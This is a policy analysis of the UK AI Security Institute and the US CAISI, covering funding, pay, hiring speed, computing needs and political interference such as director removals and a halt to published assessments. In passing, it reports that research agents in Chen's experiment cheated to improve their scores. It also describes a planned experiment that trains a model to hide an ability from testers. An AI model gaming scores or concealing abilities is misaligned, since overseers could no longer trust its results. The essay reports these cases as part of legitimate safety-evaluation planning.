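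Other assumptions could make the estimate too high. CAISI can share the cost of weapons tests with the energy and homeland security departments, and it will need fewer engineers once it has built its main tests. IFP also favours a larger CAISI and signed the April letter asking Congress for more money. If the US spent the same share of its government budget on CAISI as the UK does on AISI, it would spend roughly $350 million a year, since annual public spending is about £1.3 trillion in the UK and annual federal spending is about $7 trillion in the US. IFP calculates $850 million for the same comparison, which looks exaggerated.

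Even so, the estimate is good evidence that $15 million is too little for CAISI's assigned tasks. The $26 million version already leaves out many of them, and the administration itself requested $27 million. If Congress does not provide more, the Commerce Department could move money from NIST's main research account, which holds about $1.1 billion. IFP says roughly 70% of that account is flexible. Other agencies could also pay CAISI to test models for them, but CAISI would then have less freedom to choose its projects.

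### How does the pay compare?

The AI Security Institute's *Expression of Interest*, an advertisement for technical specialists, gives salaries from £65,000 to £145,000. Much of this is a "technical allowance" on top of a more ordinary civil service salary:

| Level | Base salary | Technical allowance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | £39,850 | £25,150–£35,150 | £65,000–£75,000 |
| 4 | £47,355 | £37,645–£47,645 | £85,000–£95,000 |
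| 5 | £61,620 | £43,380–£53,380 | £105,000–£115,000 |
| 6 | £74,605 | £50,395–£60,395 | £125,000–£135,000 |
| 7 | £74,605 | £70,395 | £145,000 |

AISI also pays 28.97% of base salary into a pension. At level 7 that adds about £21,600 a year, which is generous by private-sector standards. If the contribution also covered the allowance, it would be about £42,000.

The ordinary US federal pay scale in Washington went up to $195,200 in 2025, almost exactly what AISI's top salary is worth in dollars. IFP says CAISI would have to pay senior researchers and team leaders more than this to compete with industry, and that NIST has special senior scientific posts it could use. But those posts paid at most about $225,700 in 2025.

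Developers pay much more than institutes do. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic advertised many US research posts at base salaries above $300,000, plus company shares. A researcher who moved from one of these jobs to CAISI might lose a third of their salary and all of their shares, which can be worth more than the salary if the company grows quickly.

The gap with industry pay is probably wider for CAISI than for AISI, even though their top salaries are similar. AISI recruits mainly in London, where AI researchers usually earn less than in California. It can also offer £145,000 under its normal pay scale, while CAISI needs special powers to pay above the federal scale.

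An institute does not need to match developers' pay for every job. It competes with them most directly for people who can get the best performance out of a new model or investigate its internal workings. Statisticians, biosecurity specialists and experts on human behaviour get fewer offers from AI companies, and an institute may pay them more than a university would. Pay therefore limits AISI's persuasion experiments less than its research on models' internal workings.

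### How quickly can they hire?

A UK department must normally appoint civil servants on merit after a fair and open competition, a rule that the Civil Service Commission enforces. Managers get approval for a post, advertise it, score the applications, interview a shortlist and offer the job to the best candidate, who then waits for security checks. This process makes it harder for ministers to give jobs to friends, but a good researcher may accept another offer before the process ends.

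The commission's rules allow exceptions. Departments can appoint people with highly specialised skills for a short period, or bring them in on secondment from another employer, usually for up to two years. A specialist appointed this way may have to win an open competition to stay longer. AISI takes people on secondment, but it is unclear how much it has used the other exceptions.

AISI has more obvious freedom in other parts of hiring. Its technical posts can fall outside the government's standard pay framework for digital staff, and it may be able to employ people of any nationality. It also invites researchers to register their interest before it has a suitable vacancy, so its recruiters can approach them when a post opens.

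Ordinary federal hiring in the US has taken about 100 days on average in recent years, longer than the 59 days between Z.ai's release of GLM-5.2 and its announcement of GLM-5.3. CAISI can avoid parts of the ordinary process by using the "excepted service", a category of federal jobs with simpler hiring rules. It can also borrow staff from other agencies, which sometimes keep paying them. Under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, it can borrow people from universities, state governments and some nonprofits, but not from AI companies.

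Security checks add to the delay. Everyone joining AISI must pass a criminal record check and basic vetting before they start, and the residence rules for higher clearances shrink the pool of candidates further. In the US, a top secret clearance has often taken more than six months. In the meantime, CAISI can put a new employee to work on unclassified tests, but not on classified tests related to weapons.

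Neither institute seems to publish its average time to hire or its rate of departures. An invented example shows why both figures matter. Suppose a team of 30 loses six people a year:

- If each replacement takes 100 days, the team loses about 1.6 years of work annually, or 5% of its capacity.
- If each replacement takes nine months because the job needs a high clearance, it loses 4.5 years of work, or 15%.

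The loss is worse if the people who leave are the only ones who know how to run a particular test.

AISI and CAISI have both lost important people. Geoffrey Irving and other alignment researchers moved from AISI to the nonprofit Resolution, so AISI has to compete for staff with well-funded charities as well as companies. The White House removed a newly appointed CAISI director after four days, which higher pay or different hiring rules could not have prevented.

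### How much computing power does each kind of research need?

Testing closed models needs the least hardware, because the models run on the developers' computers. An institute pays for the tokens it uses, unless the developer provides them free. AISI's short cyber tests, for example, allowed each model up to 875 million tokens in total. At an assumed price of $5 per million, testing one model would cost up to about $4,400.

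Tests with higher token limits quickly become expensive. AISI checked its results with a limit of 50 million tokens per task. At the same price, one attempt at each of 96 tasks with that limit could cost $24,000. If CAISI ran 20 tests of that size on each of 40 models, it would spend $19 million, more than its whole budget. It can easily afford to test a few important models thoroughly, but not every version of every model.

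An institute has to own or rent hardware to experiment on open-weight models. GLM-5.3 has about 700 billion weights. If each takes one byte, the model needs 700 gigabytes of memory, or at least nine AI chips with 80 gigabytes each. Researchers can then study the model's internal activity as well as its answers.

Retraining the model needs much more memory, since the chips also have to store how each parameter should change. A common method uses about 16 bytes per parameter, which comes to 11,200 gigabytes, the memory of 140 of the same chips. Researchers can often avoid this by training a small set of added parameters and leaving the rest unchanged. They can also use a smaller model, although the results may not apply to the largest ones.

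Training a leading model from scratch is far beyond either institute. Isambard-AI in Bristol, one of the national supercomputers to which AISI has priority access, has 5,448 chips, each capable of about 10^15 operations a second. Training runs typically achieve around 40% of the maximum speed, so the whole machine would perform about 2 × 10^18 operations a second.

At that speed, Isambard-AI would take about 54 days to reach 10^25 operations, the EU AI Act's threshold for systemic risk. The largest training runs of 2025 used around 5 × 10^26 operations, by outside estimates. One of those would take Isambard-AI more than seven years, with nobody else using it.

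The UK is buying more computing power. Civil Service World reported plans for a twentyfold expansion of the AI Research Resource, the national network that includes Isambard-AI. The government has set aside £750 million for a national AI supercomputer, according to Government Technology's *£1.1 billion to back chip firms*. But even 20 machines like Isambard-AI would need more than four months to train one of the largest models of 2025. Universities and companies also want to use these machines, and developers will have trained larger models by the time the expansion is complete.

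AISI can do useful research without training a leading model. With a few hundred of Isambard-AI's chips, it could take a large open-weight model, train it to hide an ability, and see whether testers notice. It could repeat the experiment with different training methods to check that the result wasn't a fluke. Few university teams have the resources to do this regularly.

CAISI could do such experiments only occasionally. Under IFP's assumptions, the $26 million version of CAISI would have about $1.8 million a year for computing power, and the $84 million version about $5.7 million. Renting 140 chips for a month would cost about $300,000, assuming each costs $3 an hour. The smaller computing budget would cover six such months, leaving nothing for testing closed models. The Department of Energy has much larger computers, so CAISI could do more by working with its laboratories.

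Neither institute can independently study how each stage of training shapes a leading closed model. Researchers would need copies of the model from different points in its training and enough computing power to repeat some stages with changes, and only the developer has both. An institute can suggest such an experiment and check the results, but even with a bigger public supercomputer, it could not do the work without the company's help.

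### Can an institute compete without matching developers' pay?

People accept lower pay to work at an institute. AISI recruited its technical staff on government salaries, and Transformer reports that CAISI is widely thought to have some of the strongest technical talent in Washington. CAISI's head of AI safety, Paul Christiano, once led alignment research on language models at OpenAI.

AISI offers advantages that a developer cannot easily match. Its researchers can work with unreleased models from competing companies, publish their results, and choose projects without pressure to improve a product. They also have influence in government. AISI's chief technology officer, Jade Leung, advises the prime minister on AI, and in the transcript in Byrne's *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (2026), the prime minister quotes the AISI directors' November letter to MPs.

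These attractions may be worth more to a researcher than another £50,000, especially to one who has saved money from a few years at a developer. But they are less reliable than a salary because they depend on decisions the institute doesn't control. According to Transformer, CAISI's evaluations seem to have had little influence on the government's decision in June to block two Anthropic models. A researcher who had joined CAISI to influence such decisions would have had a good reason to leave.

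Secondments can fill some gaps. A university biologist who would never join the civil service might agree to spend a year helping to design a test before returning to a permanent job. But when borrowed staff leave, the institute loses much of what they learned. People on loan from a developer also have a conflict of interest if they test their employer's models or see a competitor's. IFP calls borrowed staff a "piecemeal" solution that would not be enough even for its limited version of CAISI.

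AI agents may help small teams more. They can write test code, look for mistakes in scoring, and read thousands of transcripts that no team would have time to read. In Chen and colleagues' experiment on alignment research, each agent cost roughly $4 an hour to run. At that rate, running one agent continuously for a year would cost about $36,000, around a tenth of what IFP allows for an employee.

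This would shift spending from salaries to computing power. If CAISI had 33 employees and each ran five agents continuously, the agents would cost nearly $6 million a year, or about 40% of its present budget. IFP's estimate for a CAISI of this size includes much less than that. An institute planning to rely on agents should therefore ask for a larger computing budget and for the freedom to spend money from unfilled posts on it.

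Agents also can't replace the scarcest staff, who are the people able to tell when a result is wrong. Chen's agents sometimes cheated to improve their scores, and an agent checking a test might miss the same flaw as the model taking it, especially if both came from the same developer. The more work an institute gives to agents, the more results its staff will have to check.

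## How does politics affect what institutes can study and publish?

Ministers and officials can change an institute's research without cutting its budget. They can rewrite its mandate, replace its director, stop it from publishing, or make decisions without its findings. The Trump administration did all of these to CAISI between June 2025 and June 2026. AISI has had a narrower mandate and several changes of director, but it has kept publishing.

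### New names and new mandates

Britain gave AISI its present name three days after the Paris AI summit of February 2025, where Britain and the United States declined to sign the final declaration. The timing suggests that British ministers partly wanted to please Washington, though they said the new name reflected a focus on national security.

AISI gave up research on bias and freedom of speech, which was a small loss because universities can do that research. It kept most of its other subjects. It has since published its studies of persuasion, attachment and personal advice, none of which is about security in the usual sense, and it launched the Alignment Project five months after the change.

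The narrower mandate may matter more if AISI wants to take on new work. Cavanaugh and Camilleri would like the institute to help British testing firms become trusted suppliers, but they acknowledge this goes beyond the remit of a security research body and would require "a conscious political decision".

The American change was more openly political. When Howard Lutnick announced the institute's new name, CAISI, in June 2025, he complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security", according to MeriTalk. President Biden's administration had created the institute to lead federal work on AI safety and trust. Lutnick told it to focus on demonstrable risks and also gave it commercial and diplomatic duties.

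The institute's priorities had begun to shift before it was renamed. In March 2025 Wired reported that NIST had removed "AI safety" and "AI fairness" from the skills it wanted from the institute's outside partners, and had asked them to prioritise reducing "ideological bias". A year later, a NIST presentation listed five focus areas for CAISI. Two were about spreading American AI at home and abroad, one about competition with China, and two about security. None mentioned models that pursue aims their developers did not intend.

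The switch to "super intelligence" in autumn 2026 seems to have had no effect on CAISI's research. President Trump defended the term in December by saying "It's not artificial, it's super", as reported by Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*. Some agencies were still writing "AI". The order also left existing legal definitions alone, according to Dickey, in *AI by any other name?*

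The main problem with calling current AI "superintelligence" is that it confuses readers. Researchers normally use the word for a hypothetical system that surpasses people at almost everything. NIST's recent draft on "SI-driven uplift" is about testing models that already exist, but a foreign reader could easily think it is about hypothetical ones. This is awkward for an agency trying to get other countries to adopt its terms.

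### Who runs the institute?

In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, to lead CAISI, but he lasted only four days. A department official said the department had decided to go in a different direction (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*). According to MeriTalk's summary of a Washington Post report, the White House had Burns removed after realising that he had worked for Anthropic.

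The Post's explanation fits the administration's other dealings with Anthropic. In February the Pentagon effectively blacklisted the company for refusing to loosen its safeguards on autonomous weapons and surveillance, according to Straight Arrow News' *Third AI leader out in a year*.

The White House could reasonably have worried about a conflict of interest, since Burns would have overseen tests of a former employer's models. But the usual remedy is to have someone else make decisions about that company. Few people know how to test the most capable models without having worked for a company that makes them, so excluding former employees of one leading developer removes many of the best candidates. The remaining candidates also learn that their job could depend on how the White House feels about a former employer.

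Burns's replacement was Chris Fall, who had run the Department of Energy's Office of Science during Trump's first term. Fall resigned on 20 July after about three months, and NIST's director, Arvind Raman, became CAISI's acting head while continuing to run NIST. CAISI had had three leaders in about three months. Its testers kept working, and published their joint assessment of Kimi K3 with AISI three days after Fall resigned. A change of director probably does more damage to slower work, such as negotiating access with developers or planning a two-year study.

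AISI's leadership has also changed. In September 2025 the government appointed an interim director who had been chief AI officer at GCHQ, Britain's communications intelligence agency, according to Transformer. By November 2026 the institute had two directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell. De Zoete had advised Rishi Sunak, a Conservative prime minister, on AI, and now serves under a Labour government. There is no public sign that ministers removed any AISI director over a past employer or an unwelcome finding. But choosing someone from an intelligence agency fitted the new emphasis on security, and a director's background can influence research even if ministers give no instructions.

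### The halt to published assessments

In May 2026 the Commerce Department removed a section of its website about CAISI's testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI, without explanation. On 9 June the Wall Street Journal reported that officials had told CAISI to stop publishing its model assessments while the government implemented the president's June order on AI testing (summarised in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*). Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, was among the officials who gave the instruction. His office later asked developers to withhold new models from AISI.

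The directive came as officials grew more worried that models such as Anthropic's Mythos could help people carry out cyberattacks or make biological weapons. A detailed report might show an attacker which model to use. But CAISI's assessments mostly give benchmark scores, and CAISI could have left out any dangerous details and published the rest.

The halt may also have been part of a dispute about who should do the testing. The June order assigned the Treasury, the NSA and CISA to build a classified cyber benchmark. People familiar with the matter told the Journal that some officials thought this duplicated work CAISI already did.

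Ted Budd, a Republican senator from North Carolina, objected in a letter to Cairncross and the president's science adviser. His argument was mostly about competition with China (Office of Senator Ted Budd, *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models*, 2026). CAISI had publicly compared Chinese models with American ones and warned businesses about security flaws in DeepSeek's models. Budd asked the administration to let CAISI publish "to the extent possible" and to have it work alongside the NSA.

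CAISI resumed publishing assessments in July, starting with GLM-5.2, so the halt lasted a few weeks at most for Chinese models. It is unclear whether Budd's letter made any difference. It is also unclear whether officials lifted the halt completely or exempted only Chinese models.

The GLM-5.2 report also included scores for Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, so officials had not banned all public information about American models. But NIST has listed no separate assessment of an American model since then. It had listed none in the year before the halt either, so outsiders can't tell how much the halt still affects what CAISI publishes.

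### The withdrawal of Mythos 5 and Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5, the public version of Mythos 5 with extra safeguards, in the second week of June 2026. Days later the Commerce Department, citing national security, ordered the company to cut off foreign access to both models. Anthropic withdrew them completely, perhaps because it couldn't reliably tell which users were foreign. Conner dates the order to 12 June and the models' return to 1 July.

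CAISI seems to have tested the model in the days before the order, and Fall reportedly received a briefing on what it could do. But Transformer concluded that CAISI's results had little influence on the decision. It cites a Politico list of seven officials who took part in the first discussions, which included Cairncross, Lutnick and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent but not Fall. Fall held technical meetings with Anthropic and other officials the following Monday, after the department had acted.

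CAISI does not seem to have driven the decision to restore access either. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) reports that Bessent was worried about what Mythos could do to the financial system, and that the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, helped reopen talks with Anthropic. According to Transformer, the two then pressed the Commerce Department to work with the company on restoring access.

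These accounts rely heavily on unnamed officials, and CAISI's findings may have reached Lutnick in ways that reporters didn't hear about. An institute shouldn't expect to make the final decision, because ministers have to consider diplomacy and trade as well as test results. But CAISI could have helped to answer the technical question of whether Fable 5's safeguards worked, and the answer should have mattered a great deal to the decision.

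Using export controls made it easier for the department to act without such evidence. US law exempts most export control decisions from the usual court review of government action, so the department did not have to defend its reasoning to a judge. The Brennan Center (2026), a legal policy institute, called the ban "chaotic" and suggested it might preview how the administration would regulate AI.

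CAISI may have gained some influence since. Transformer reported in July that CAISI was expected to play a "crucial" role in the voluntary framework for testing new models.

### Did the research itself change?

The table compares some of what NIST published about the centre's work before and after June 2025.

| Subject | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Tests of named models | Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1, both with AISI | Models from DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Z.ai |
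| Dangerous misuse | Draft guidelines for developers on managing the risk | Draft methods for uplift studies |
| AI agents | Tests of how attackers hijack them | More hijacking tests, research on cheating, and practices for handling incidents |
| Work with other countries | Co-hosting the first meeting of the international network | A joint test of Kimi K3 with AISI |

The biggest change is that the models CAISI names in its reports are now all Chinese. This may be partly for practical reasons, since CAISI can download an open-weight Chinese model and publish whatever it finds, while an American developer that shares an unreleased model may want the results kept private. But OpenAI and Anthropic accepted published reports in 2024, and AISI still publishes reports that name their models, so the administration's priorities are probably a large part of the reason.

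Research on most of the other subjects continued. CAISI's research on hijacking and misuse began under Biden and has grown under Trump. Two people familiar with CAISI told Transformer that it was still testing and researching the most advanced models as before, and that it had completed far more evaluations than it had published. NIST's list, which goes back to late 2024, includes no alignment research from either administration, so the Trump administration did not create that gap.

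Politics has therefore changed what the public learns from CAISI more clearly than what CAISI tests. Outsiders can't tell from a list of publications which projects researchers didn't propose because they expected trouble, or who chose not to apply for a job. These effects could be larger than the visible ones.

AISI's published research has changed less than its new name suggests. The clearest loss is its research on bias, but its research on alignment has grown since it dropped "safety" from its name.

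### Should an institute keep its distance from politicians?

Making an institute more independent could protect it from political interference, but could also reduce its influence. AISI has influence largely because it is close to the government, as the prime minister's quick response to its directors' November letter suggests.

CAISI has the disadvantages of being inside government but fewer of the benefits. It is in the same department that blocked the Anthropic models, but its findings seem to have had little influence. An institute gains influence only if decision-makers want its advice, and moving it closer to them doesn't guarantee that they will.

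AISI has the advantage that British politicians of both main parties have so far wanted its advice. It has worked under three prime ministers, two Labour and one Conservative. But it is part of a ministry and no law requires it to exist, so a future government could quickly close it or change its mandate without a vote in Parliament.

### How could the law protect an institute?

CAISI's duties are not written into law either. The AI Security and Innovation Act, which a House committee considered in June 2026, would write them into law and slightly increase the centre's budget. If it passed, an administration could no longer abolish CAISI or rewrite its basic duties without Congress, and the added stability might help the centre recruit.

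Such a law would not have prevented most of what happened in 2026. The administration could still have removed Burns and ignored CAISI's tests of Fable 5. It could probably also have stopped CAISI's reports, unless the law also required CAISI to publish them.

Protecting the director from dismissal is difficult in the United States. The commissioner of the Bureau of Labor Statistics, which publishes the official employment figures, has a four-year term set by law, but President Trump fired the commissioner in August 2025 after a weak jobs report. Congress could try to limit a president's reasons for dismissing CAISI's director, but in 2020 and 2021 the Supreme Court struck down such limits for two other agencies led by a single person.

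Publication may be easier to protect. The bureau announces the dates of its reports in advance, so people would notice a missing one. It also kept publishing after the commissioner's dismissal. Congress could similarly require CAISI to publish a summary of each assessment within, say, 60 days of a model's release. Officials could classify dangerous details, but would have to tell a congressional committee what they had removed.

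Britain's Office for Budget Responsibility, which produces the government's economic forecasts, is a good model for AISI. A 2011 law requires it to publish forecasts at least twice a year and gives it complete discretion over how it does its job. A committee of MPs must approve the appointment or dismissal of its chair. AISI could have similar protections and still brief ministers every week.

Some members of Congress want to move CAISI out of NIST. The Great American AI Act, drafted by Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, would keep it in the Commerce Department but have it license the private organisations that audit AI models. Developers would need a licensed auditor but would not have to follow its recommendations. A smaller bill asks only for a study of moving CAISI within the department.

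Lawmakers have discussed moving CAISI from the commerce department to the energy, defence or state departments. Commerce's mission is to promote economic growth, which can conflict with testing for safety, and the energy department has more experience with secrets and large computers. But every department answers to the president, so a move would offer little protection from the White House. Moving to the defence department could make things worse, because CAISI would then be under the same leaders who blacklisted Anthropic. CAISI also needs companies to trust it, and being part of NIST helps because NIST has a long reputation for careful, neutral measurement.

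The Federation of American Scientists has proposed a national laboratory that would be further removed from politics. The government would pay for it, but a university or nonprofit would run it, as Caltech runs the Jet Propulsion Laboratory for NASA. The researchers would work for the operator, so the White House could not easily dismiss them. The proposal also says researchers should be able to publish their work, partly because this would attract people who would never join the civil service.

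A small version would employ dozens of people and cost a few tens of millions of dollars a year. The federation compares a full version to the Software Engineering Institute, which has about 700 staff and a budget of around $130 million.

Such a laboratory would still depend on the Commerce Department for its budget and contract. The federation cites an expert panel that thought the best sponsors set the research objectives and let the laboratory decide how to meet them. But it also says the Department of Energy tightened oversight of its own laboratories, which led to complaints of micromanagement. A laboratory's contract should therefore set out its right to publish from the start, before anyone has a reason to suppress a result.

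### What do the midterm elections change?

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026 and take control in January 2027. Committee chairs can then demand documents and testimony that the administration has kept private. They could ask who ordered the publication halt, what CAISI had found when the department blocked Fable 5, and why Burns had to leave. The law firm WilmerHale, in *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), expects AI to top the new Congress's agenda and to be the subject of hearings and subpoenas.

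This could give CAISI some protection even if no bill passes. An official who knows a committee may ask for an assessment has less reason to suppress it. But hearings happen after the damage is done, and the administration can resist subpoenas for months. CAISI's director also doesn't need Senate approval, so the new majority can't block an appointment.

New laws are more likely than before but still need President Trump's signature, or a two-thirds vote in both houses to override a veto. Bills that haven't passed by early January, probably including the AI Security and Innovation Act, will lapse, and members will have to reintroduce them. The three main proposals to regulate the most advanced models would all put the regulator in the Commerce Department. Unless Congress adds rules on publication and appointments, that regulator would be open to the same pressures as CAISI.

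Congress also controls spending, so it could give CAISI more money in a budget bill that the president would find hard to veto, on the condition that CAISI publish its assessments. Budd's letter suggests that some Republicans would support this, particularly for reports on Chinese models. Democrats would do well to keep that support, because CAISI will be easier to sideline if Republicans come to see it as a Democratic project.
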